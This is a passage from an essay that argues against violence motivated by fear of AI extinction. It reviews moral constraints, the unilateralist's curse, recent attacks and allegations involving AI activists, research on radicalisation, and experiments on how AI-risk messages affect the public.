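At that level the argument for forbidden acts doesn't need the theory either. A person who thinks that killing someone would cut the risk from 10% to 9% expects the killing to save 80 million lives. He doesn't rely on tiny probabilities or on future generations, so he would reach the same wrong conclusion even if he ignored such probabilities and capped the value of future lives.

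### Limits that hold whatever the stakes

One premise that may be false is that the right act is always the one with the highest expected value. Almost everyone thinks a surgeon must not kill a healthy visitor to save five dying patients with his organs, even though more people would survive. Philosophers call such limits moral constraints. If they are absolute, the argument fails however many lives are at stake.

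Absolute constraints are hard to defend in extreme cases. Many people who would stop a surgeon from killing one patient to save five would hesitate if killing one innocent person were certain to save eight billion and nothing else could. They hold that constraints can be overridden when the stakes are high enough, and extinction is an obvious candidate.

But in the example, the killer is assumed to know what the killing will achieve and that no other way exists. Nobody who contemplates violence over AI knows either. Even someone who thinks constraints can be overridden could reasonably demand near certainty first, and an argument that violence would make extinction "a little less likely" does not provide it.

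Some people who think only consequences ultimately matter still accept constraints. Rule consequentialists, for example, judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. A rule permitting murder whenever the murderer calculates a benefit would do badly by that standard.

### People who trust their own sums

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, defends constraints by pointing to flaws in human judgment. He suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that their taking power would benefit everyone, when it tends to benefit themselves. The feeling that a harmful act is justified is therefore poor evidence, because it comes from what he calls "corrupted hardware". He concludes that people should keep rules such as not murdering for the good of the tribe even when murder seems to benefit the tribe. In *Ethical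 Injunctions*, from the same year, he argues that it is far more likely that you have made a mistake than that murdering an innocent person who helped you is right.

Some invented numbers show how strong this can be. Suppose that killing for the greater good really would be for the best in one out of every 10,000 situations where someone considers it, and that people always recognise those cases. Suppose they also wrongly convince themselves in 1% of the other 9,999. Then about 101 people will feel sure, and one of them will be right. Feeling sure raises the chance of being right a hundredfold, but only to about 1%.

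Nobody knows the real numbers, and the evolutionary explanation is speculative. Yudkowsky also allows that a mind without this flaw might be right to break the rule, so his constraint is weaker than an absolute one. Its advantage is that it can appeal to someone who already accepts that only consequences count.

Writers returned to his essay in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give his fortune to causes that included preventing human extinction, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. It is unclear how far he reasoned that the ends justified the means, but people who supported the same causes felt they had to say publicly that committing fraud to advance them was unacceptable.

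### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each person's judgment were fairly good, a group in which anyone can act alone will often do the wrong thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If N people each have an independent chance p of wrongly thinking that a harmful act is good, the chance that at least one of them does it is

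1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to carry out a harmful act, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The harm then happens even if the other nine judge correctly and hold back.

| People able to act | Each has a 5% chance of misjudging | Each has a 0.1% chance of misjudging |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |
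| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Nobody in this calculation is selfish or unusually foolish. Bostrom and colleagues compare the situation to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. They also give the example of 19th-century Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a few would do little harm and released them, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

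The figures assume that people's errors are independent. Members of one online community who read the same essays will tend to make the same mistakes. This lowers the chance that at least one of them acts, but when they go wrong, several may act.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so. They can compare notes, vote, or defer to existing law if it guards against the problem. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", so a person may still believe that everyone else is wrong. Someone who can't consult anybody should require a much better expected result than she would if the decision were hers alone. In their model, where estimates typically miss the true value by about one unit, each of four people should act only if she thinks the benefit is more than one unit,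 not just more than zero.

A person considering violence over AI can apply this without mathematics. Thousands of people who share his estimate of the risk could do what he is considering, and they have decided against it. Their restraint is evidence that he has overlooked something.

The argument against acting alone faces serious objections. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, even though most of his colleagues with access presumably opposed the leak. Many people now think he was right. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a vote should perhaps include everyone an act affects, in which case Ellsberg might have won. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues more broadly that acting alone has generally been beneficial. That may be true of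 publishing and inventing, but it is a poor guide to killing, because a mistaken killing can't be corrected afterwards the way a mistaken pamphlet can.

The curse also applies to AI developers. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their superintelligence is safe, the chance that at least one builds it is 41%. This is a strong argument for rules that bind every developer. Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws only move the problem from companies to countries, because the country with the most optimistic view will allow what the others forbid. Binding every developer would take an international agreement.

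### Whether violence would lower the risk

Violence destroys the trust that an agreement on AI needs. Rival governments and companies would have to believe one another's promises and admit inspectors. Someone who breaks laws or promises whenever the expected number of lives saved is large enough will always think it is large enough when the risk is extinction, so nobody has a reason to rely on their word. If people come to associate concern about AI with this behavior, they will be slower to trust anyone who raises that concern.

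After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, campaigners against AI development condemned the attack. Some warned that violence would help critics discredit them, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and lead officials to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and cooperation between countries harder.

Yudkowsky (2026) adds in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that violence could not work, because companies can replace any executive or researcher. If a government shut down one company, its competitors would buy the computer chips it no longer needed. Stopping 5% of AI research would only delay extinction slightly, not save 5% of humanity. He writes that a desperate parent does not cure a child's cancer by killing puppies, however certain the diagnosis. Being more certain of the danger therefore does not make violence more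 effective.

One commenter objected to the essay's comparison with killing puppies, because people who attack an AI executive believe he is part of the cause. The commenter suggested that a closer comparison would be someone who kills smokers to fight cancer. The correction is fair, but the attack would still fail, because removing one contributor leaves the rest of the industry in place.

Yudkowsky also cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, which other commenters disputed. One, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. Another argued that such research is biased, since successful violent groups can frighten people out of calling them violent and few academics want to publish the finding that violence works. The best-known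 studies, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, cover campaigns for independence or regime change, not for a particular policy.

The argument that violence is futile also has a weakness, because it depends on how the industry happens to work. Yudkowsky concedes that slowing research gains a little time, and someone who valued that time highly could redo the calculation and conclude that violence is justified. He prefers the argument because it should persuade even people who have no scruples, but it shouldn't replace the scruples of people who do. Together with the earlier reasons for distrusting such calculations, it leaves very little support for the claim that a forbidden act would lower the risk. For example, an attack with an even chance of lowering the risk by two in a million or, through a backlash, raising it by three in a million would cause 4,000 additional deaths on average in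 a population of eight billion.

### The 2023 call for airstrikes

Critics of Yudkowsky answer that he has called for violence himself. In a TIME article published on 29 March 2023, he proposed shutting down all large AI training runs, including governments' own, and keeping them shut by international agreement. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should fear war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

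Marc Andreessen and others called this an incitement to violence, and did so again after the attack on Altman's house. Yudkowsky replies in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that people who quote him as wanting to bomb or "nuke" data centres made up the quotes. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, using conventional weapons and only if diplomacy failed. He thinks that saying so in advance makes the use of force less likely.

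He distinguishes lawful force from private violence. In a country that works well, people know who may use force against them and how to avoid it, for example by paying their taxes to stay out of jail. Private violence comes with no such rules, so nobody can stay safe by obeying them. He admits that laws can be unjust, and that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it.

The unilateralist's curse is another, and I think better, reason for the distinction. When a legislature or a group of governments decides to use force, many people have to agree that it is justified, so one person's error is less likely to decide the outcome. Courts and voters can also hold the decision-makers to account afterwards.

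In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (April 2026), the podcast host Liron Shapira defended the TIME article against John Alioto, an AI engineer. Shapira, who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at around 50%, argued that any enforced treaty implies force against those who break it, so proposing one is no more a call for violence than proposing any other law. Alioto did not blame him for the attacks, but objected that nobody can justify so high a probability, and that the policy is violent even if the probability is right. He asked whether the allies would strike a data centre under the Kremlin if Russia had never signed the treaty. He also thought that violent language makes people stop listening, and recommended following Carl Sagan, who campaigned against nuclear weapons with arguments.

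The article supports Alioto on countries that refuse to sign. It refers to a country "outside the agreement", and Shapira's answer that violators bring the consequences on themselves doesn't apply to a country that never signed. It is also unclear whether such a strike would be lawful. The United Nations Charter forbids attacks on other states except in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, which any of its five permanent members can veto. Supporters of the treaty would have to persuade those members or argue that a dangerous data centre counts as an attack.

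Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that states are not always the predictable party. Parliament fought Charles I because the king was breaking established rules, and some governments today make so many exceptions to their own laws that nobody can avoid their violence by obeying. This is a good reason not to treat violence as justified just because a state did it, but it does little to justify a private attack in a country with courts and elections, where the attacker still has lawful ways to oppose what AI companies do.

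Governments can also reason badly from the risk of extinction to extreme measures, and they have far more weapons. Yudkowsky accepts some risk of nuclear retaliation to enforce a ban. Suppose a strike on an unmonitored data centre carried a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange that would kill 100 million people. The expected toll would be five million deaths. Counting only people alive today, the strike would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 1,600, or about 0.06 percentage points, to save lives on average. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate might believe that a single data centre adds that much risk, but someone who accepts LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% could not, because 1 in 1,600 is more than six times his estimate of the total risk.

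## Who turns to extreme action, and whether warnings contribute

One person can attack an executive's home, whereas a strike on a data centre would need a government's order. Very few people who expect a catastrophe ever commit such an attack. Psychologists have tried to find out what distinguishes those who do, mostly by asking people what actions they would support.

### Contempt and blocked routes

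In 2011 Nicole Tausch, Julia Becker and colleagues published surveys of three groups with a grievance: 332 German students facing tuition fees, 156 Indian Muslims asked about their group's disadvantage, and 466 British Muslims asked about British foreign policy. The researchers distinguished ordinary protest, such as demonstrations, from action that breaks society's rules, including violence.

Angry people were more willing to join ordinary protest, but anger had little or no connection with rule-breaking. Contempt showed the opposite pattern. People who are angry with a government still want something from it, such as a change of policy, whereas people who feel contempt have given up on it. Those who believed their group could achieve its aims were more willing to join ordinary protest and less willing to break the rules. Tausch and colleagues suggest that people who think they cannot win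 may feel they have nothing to lose.

These are correlations between attitudes, so they can't show that hopelessness makes anyone violent. The 2011 surveys also didn't distinguish doubt about peaceful methods from doubt about every method. In 2016 Rim Saab, Tausch and colleagues measured separately how well people thought peaceful action worked and how well they thought aggression worked, and found that support for aggressive action depended on both.

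That helps explain how the same hopelessness can lead to passivity in one person and violence in another. Suppose two people have both concluded that no legislature will ever restrain AI companies. One becomes a fatalist because she thinks force would fail too, while the other thinks force might succeed. The fatalist's conclusion is probably far more common, but a speaker who tells a large audience that lawful action is useless encourages both conclusions. Hart and Feldman found that a single paragraph about an unresponsive government lowered people's belief that it listens. Nobody has tested whether such a message about AI makes anyone more accepting of violence.

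### Conviction, significance and harm

Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the feeling that a position is a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or convention. In a 2001 study, she and David Houston had people read about a murder suspect who was either executed after a trial or killed by a vigilante. When readers were sure that he was guilty, they thought the two deaths were about equally fair. People who are certain of the right outcome may care less about how it is reached. But moral conviction also makes people more likely to vote, so a campaign that reduced it would lose much of its lawful support.

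Arie Kruglanski argues that people become violent extremists when three things combine: a need to matter, often after a failure or humiliation; a story in which violence makes them matter; and a network of people who endorse the story. In 2017 Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski analysed 1,496 Americans who had committed ideologically motivated crimes or joined extremist groups. Those who had suffered failures at work or in relationships, or who had radical friends, were more likely to have used violence.

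Few stories offer a person as much significance as saving the human race. A peaceful campaign against extinction offers it too, so on this account it matters a great deal whether a person's friends tell a peaceful version of the story or an extreme one.

Concern for humanity as a whole does not in itself make people willing to hurt anyone. In 2018 Guy Kahane and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures two attitudes that utilitarians combine. Impartial beneficence means caring equally about everyone, for example by thinking that we should give a kidney to a stranger who needs it. Instrumental harm means accepting that innocent people may have to suffer if more people benefit. In the general public the two were only weakly related. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to be more empathetic, while people who scored high on instrumental harm had more psychopathic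 traits. A warning that stresses how many lives are at stake appeals mainly to impartial beneficence.

Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with members of terrorist groups and found a history of mental illness in about a third of the lone actors but under 4% of the group members. In an earlier analysis of the lone actors, Gill and colleagues found that almost two-thirds had told family or friends what they intended. Both studies included only people who had planned or carried out attacks, so they don't show how many people with similar histories never do so.

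### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that early on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

He had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to court documents described by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026). He was also carrying a document in which he wrote that he planned to kill Altman and appeared to name the heads of other AI companies, according to the federal complaint, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*.

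California prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty. He also faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and attempting to destroy property with explosives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had a history of autism and mental illness. According to Newsday, she also said that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, and that his actions came from a mental health crisis, not a wish to harm anyone.

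In July Ward said he had been in acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), but that the defence was not seeking it for now. No court had yet tested either side's account when the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified a trial.

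Moreno-Gama had some contact with two activist groups. About two years before the attack, he joined the public Discord chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. He posted 34 messages there, including "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* adds that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, that moderators warned him about one ambiguous message, and that he had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events.

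He also joined the public forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that wants a permanent ban, and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting, according to a statement the group made after the attack (quoted in Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* describes a second attack on Altman's home a few days later, in which someone in a vehicle appeared to fire a gun towards the property. OpenAI said this shooting was unrelated, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. In the same month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Police named no suspect or motive. Local opponents of data centres mostly object to noise and electricity bills,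 so the Indianapolis shooting may have had nothing to do with fear of extinction.

### Stop AI and its co-founder

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after breaking with PauseAI US over tactics. They wanted to use civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of AI companies, but PauseAI US forbids breaking the law.

According to Matthew Hall, by then the group's leader, Kirchner punched him in November 2025 after Hall refused him access to its money. Hall said Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress and no longer thought nonviolence worked. Stop AI expelled Kirchner and reported its fears to the police. When members later found his home unlocked and empty, they also alerted security staff at the main AI companies. WIRED reported that on 21 November OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices.

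Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and did not believe he had a weapon. A caller also reported a man near one of the offices, but City Journal notes that it was unclear whether the man was Kirchner. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and no court has heard these allegations.

If Hall's account is right, Kirchner is the clearest example of the pattern in the surveys. He tried peaceful protest, then peaceful law-breaking, and concluded that both were too slow. But Reichstadter followed the same path, including arrests and a hunger strike outside Anthropic, and nobody has accused him of violence.

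### The Zizians

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) also cites the Zizians, a small group named after its alleged leader, Ziz LaSota. LaSota came from the rationalist community, an online movement in which concern about AI is common, and Abrams writes that she embraced violence as a way to stop AI. Investigators link the group to six deaths.

| Who died | When | What prosecutors have alleged |
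|---|---|---|
| A member, during an attack on the group's landlord in California | 2022 | Two other members took part in the attack |
| The parents of another member, in Pennsylvania | 2022 | Their daughter killed them, not acting alone |
| The same landlord | January 2025 | A member killed him |
| A border agent and a member, in a shootout in Vermont | January 2025 | A second member murdered the agent |

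The account of the deaths comes mainly from WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, which reported in February 2026 that seven members were in jail awaiting trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont* describes the grand jury indictment of the Vermont defendant, who has pleaded not guilty to the murder charge. Prosecutors did not charge the daughter, who had earlier denied any role, until June 2026, according to Ramer's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*. LaSota faces gun charges, not murder charges. She will represent herself in the federal case, according to Fenton's (2026) *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

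None of the people who died worked on AI. The killings appear, from what has been reported, to have arisen from a dispute with a landlord, a family conflict and a traffic stop. Members of the group also held radical views on veganism, animal rights and gender identity. People who fear AI can become violent, as this group did, but these killings are poor evidence that fear of AI was the reason.

### Who is responsible

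After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, said "doomers" should look at what they had helped to incite. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He also criticized extravagant optimism, such as promises that everyone will soon live in a beachside home (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*).

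Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes the fullest case that warnings can contribute to extreme action. She argues that people who expect the end of the world accept more risk and feel released from ordinary moral rules. Islamic State used apocalyptic prophecy to recruit and to justify brutality, and white supremacists who hope to hasten society's collapse have attacked people and infrastructure. She fears that dire predictions about AI will have a similar effect, whether or not they are sincere. Techdirt made a similar argument about Kirchner.

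The comparison with Islamic State overlooks that its propaganda told followers to kill, whereas the best-known warnings about AI ask for laws, treaties or resignations. A 1969 US Supreme Court ruling also draws this line, allowing the government to punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Extinction estimates do not come close to meeting that test.

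Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, answers that warnings can contribute to violence without explicitly calling for it. She told Fortune that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose. This fits Kruglanski's theory quite well. Weiss-Blatt acknowledges that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, never advocates violence, but says Elmore keeps "raising the stakes".

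Those who give the warnings reply that their warnings are sincere. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls violence morally wrong, says that the catastrophic risks are real, and insists that a pause is achievable. The group also says that some frightened people have lost faith in democracy, which at worst can lead to violence. It therefore agrees with its critics that despair is dangerous but disagrees about whether frank warnings cause it.

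Campaigners also point out that AI executives have issued the same warnings. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A Platformer columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, adds that OpenAI has lobbied against bills that would regulate it while asking its critics to trust the democratic process. He argues that people who think votes and laws can restrain AI companies are much less likely to turn to violence. The surveys by Tausch and colleagues give this some support. If he is right, a company that blocks regulation may contribute to the risk of violence as much as a campaigner who exaggerates the risk from AI.

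The executives' record shows that activists are not solely responsible for the warnings, but it does not show that the warnings are harmless. It is also unclear what calmer language would require. Abrams thinks that leaders must be transparent about risks and that the discussion should rest on "facts and not fear". But if Hubinger believes that the chance of extinction is above 10%, saying so will frighten people however soberly he puts it. He can avoid showing contempt for his opponents or claiming that nothing lawful will work, but he can't make the number less alarming without misreporting it.

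### What a few cases can show about cause

A great many people have heard these warnings. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 19% of American adults, or about 49 million people, were very concerned that AI might end the human race. Even if every allegation against Moreno-Gama and Kirchner is true, that is two people out of 49 million, or roughly one in 25 million. Abrams herself cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, and almost none of them attacked anyone over it.

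Such a low rate shows that warnings are nowhere near sufficient to make a person violent, but they could still raise the risk, because even a doubled rate would be very low. Suppose we would expect one person to turn to violence over AI in this period even with much milder warnings. If cases arise independently, the chance of seeing two or more would still be about 26%. So two cases are far too few to tell whether stronger warnings doubled the rate or had no effect on it.

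A warning can also contribute to an attack in more than one way. Someone who has never heard that AI may cause extinction will not attack an AI executive for that reason, so in a weak sense the warnings contributed to any attack with that motive. The more important question is whether the attacker would otherwise have done nothing violent or would have found another target. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, then without a story about imminent extinction and named companies he might have fixed on some other fear, or he might have harmed no one. A diagnosis doesn't settle the matter, because nobody can observe what he would have done without the warnings.

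Comparing technology protests adds only a little information. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people between 1978 and 1995 because he thought industrial society was a disaster. He did so long before anyone published a p(doom), so violent opposition to technology does not depend on extinction estimates. The English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed machines in the 1810s because they feared for their livelihoods. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, says the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, and he warns against blaming peaceful groups for violent individuals.

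These cases also omit anyone whom a peaceful movement kept from violence. PauseAI argues that without organised groups there would be more "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". This is plausible, and Kruglanski's theory would predict it, but it also suits PauseAI's interests and is about as hard to test as Weiss-Blatt's claim. A useful test would follow many newcomers to such groups over time and compare changes in their views on violence with changes among equally worried people who never join.

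### How groups try to prevent escalation

After the attack, Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejected the idea that the AI safety community was to blame. But he said the community must actively prevent radicalisation, because others can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action.

PauseAI US already requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. At protests, organisers check every sign and turn away any that might suggest violence, even by showing blood, and a volunteer makes sure that nobody blocks the pavement. These rules protect the group's reputation, and they also make clear to newcomers what the people around them will not accept. In Kruglanski's theory, those people have a good deal of influence.

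Moreno-Gama's case shows a weakness in moderation. When he asked about talk of violence on Stop AI's forum, he was told it would get him banned, and he went quiet. The rule kept such talk off the forum but gave nobody a reason to find out why he had asked. If most lone attackers tell someone beforehand, a question like his deserves a private conversation as well as a warning, and sometimes a call to the police. Moderators can't do this for every dark joke on a public server, and most people who ask such a question are probably harmless.

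Stop AI did much better with Kirchner, whom its members knew well. They refused him the money, expelled him, told the police and warned the companies he might have threatened. One of them was OpenAI, whose front doors protesters had locked that February. In its public statement, Stop AI also told him that, as far as it knew, he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from", which gave him a reason to stop. One reader thought that ending the statement with "We WILL win" was a bad misjudgment on a day when hundreds of OpenAI employees feared an attack.

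Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, told Fortune that the attack on Altman's home made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do". After the attack, PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama and began deleting his messages, as it does with every banned user, but stopped because investigators might need them.

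## What experiments on AI risk messages found

PauseAI and its critics disagree about whether frank warnings drive people to despair. A few violent cases cannot settle the question, and experiments are a better test. Researchers have run a number of experiments on AI messages, mostly between 2023 and 2025, and participants usually answered questions minutes after reading.

The results matter to campaigners, who disagree about what to tell the public. Some want to say plainly that AI could kill everyone. Others want to begin with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs and chatbots that endanger children, and use that concern to win rules that also guard against catastrophe.

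### Frightening and hopeful articles

Johanna Roniger ran one of the earliest experiments for a master's dissertation at Oxford. It probably dates from 2023 or 2024, since she reused questions from 2023 polls. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three said that AI was advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article covered only the danger, the hopeful one stressed promising work on reducing it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

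| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What seemed to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | Fearful article raised it most, then mixed, then hopeful | Fear, partly offset by the fearful article's lower credibility |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | All three raised it, with no significant difference between them | Fear, credibility and the belief that regulation would work |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fearful article raised it most | Fear increased support and hope reduced it |
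| Intention to read or talk about the risk | Fearful and hopeful articles raised it slightly | Strong emotion of either kind |

The fearful article raised the share of people who called the risk extremely high from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it extremely low to a third of the comparison group's. Support for regulation was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the small difference could be due to chance. These readers were also more convinced that regulation would work, as the extended parallel process model predicts.

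Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so the fearful article may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to fear. She randomised which article people read but not the emotions they felt, so the explanations in the last column rest on correlations. Readers found the fearful article less credible, even though it still alarmed them most, which may be her most useful finding for anyone who gives blunt warnings.

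### How far one warning moves people

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, reports that the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

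The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. People who already knew the arguments well seldom changed their estimates.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

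Newcomers' views may have shifted most because they had the most to learn, or because they had not yet heard the best counterarguments. The results don't show which explanation is right. The study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

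Reading a warning can also change what people say, at least for a while. Noah Wilson reports a pilot study in which people spent about three minutes on an article explaining superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more in favour of federal regulation.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

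Critics have often complained that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some groups read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats, others read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and introductions in the style of the New York Times.

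The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines had no consistent effect on worries about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance.

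A few headlines about extinction do not seem to distract readers from current AI risks. The experiments could not test whether years of such headlines distract journalists or legislators, who decide which problems get attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that the debate about current and future risks should not be "either-or".

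Whatever they had read, participants thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones, yet rated the two about equally serious if they happened. This suggests they may not have been picturing the death of everyone, and their ratings resemble the numbness to scale that psychologists have found with other disasters.

### Jobs, children and extinction in a ranking

The strongest evidence for starting with present harms comes from a test in October 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

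Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction did worst. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking like this shows only which messages people prefer. The extinction messages could rank last and still persuade everyone who saw them on their own. The test had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show that even the top-ranked messages would make anyone act. It also used only three messages per theme. One odd message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme, and different extinction messages might also have ranked higher.

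Participants in the researchers' own focus groups cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. This raises a doubt about messages that focus on jobs.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a stake in finding messages that work. They also say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to come last.

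Trippenbach and colleagues have less evidence for their explanations than for the result itself. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers they have never experienced, but they admit that nobody has tested these ideas on AI messages. The first idea relies on terror management theory, and Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues found no support for that theory's predictions about fear appeals. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After* as a film that changed opinion on nuclear weapons, but surveys at the time found that views on arms control did not change.

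### What job warnings do when people can act

Only one of these experiments offered people a real action and reported how many took it. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either a statement by an invented politician or no statement (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). The statement said that automation and AI would destroy jobs, that they would create jobs, or that their effect on jobs was uncertain. People could then say whether they would sign one of three petitions, and follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

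The gloomy statement raised the share of participants who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign any petition. The cheerful statement lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points, and the uncertain one by 3.5. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again, and the groups no longer differed in the policies they supported.

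Almost 43% of the participants had said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did. The researchers could not match signatures to statements, so they don't know whether the gloomy statement changed how many people signed. The gap matters for the other studies here because most of them rely on what people say they would do. If the same ratio held elsewhere, about one in fourteen people who said they would act would do so.

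In Granulo and colleagues' experiments, too, people who read that AI replaces labour were less willing to engage politically than people who read that it creates jobs. With Battiston and colleagues' result, this is a serious problem for campaigners who want to start with jobs. People say job loss worries them most, but the experiments do not show that talking about it gets them to act.

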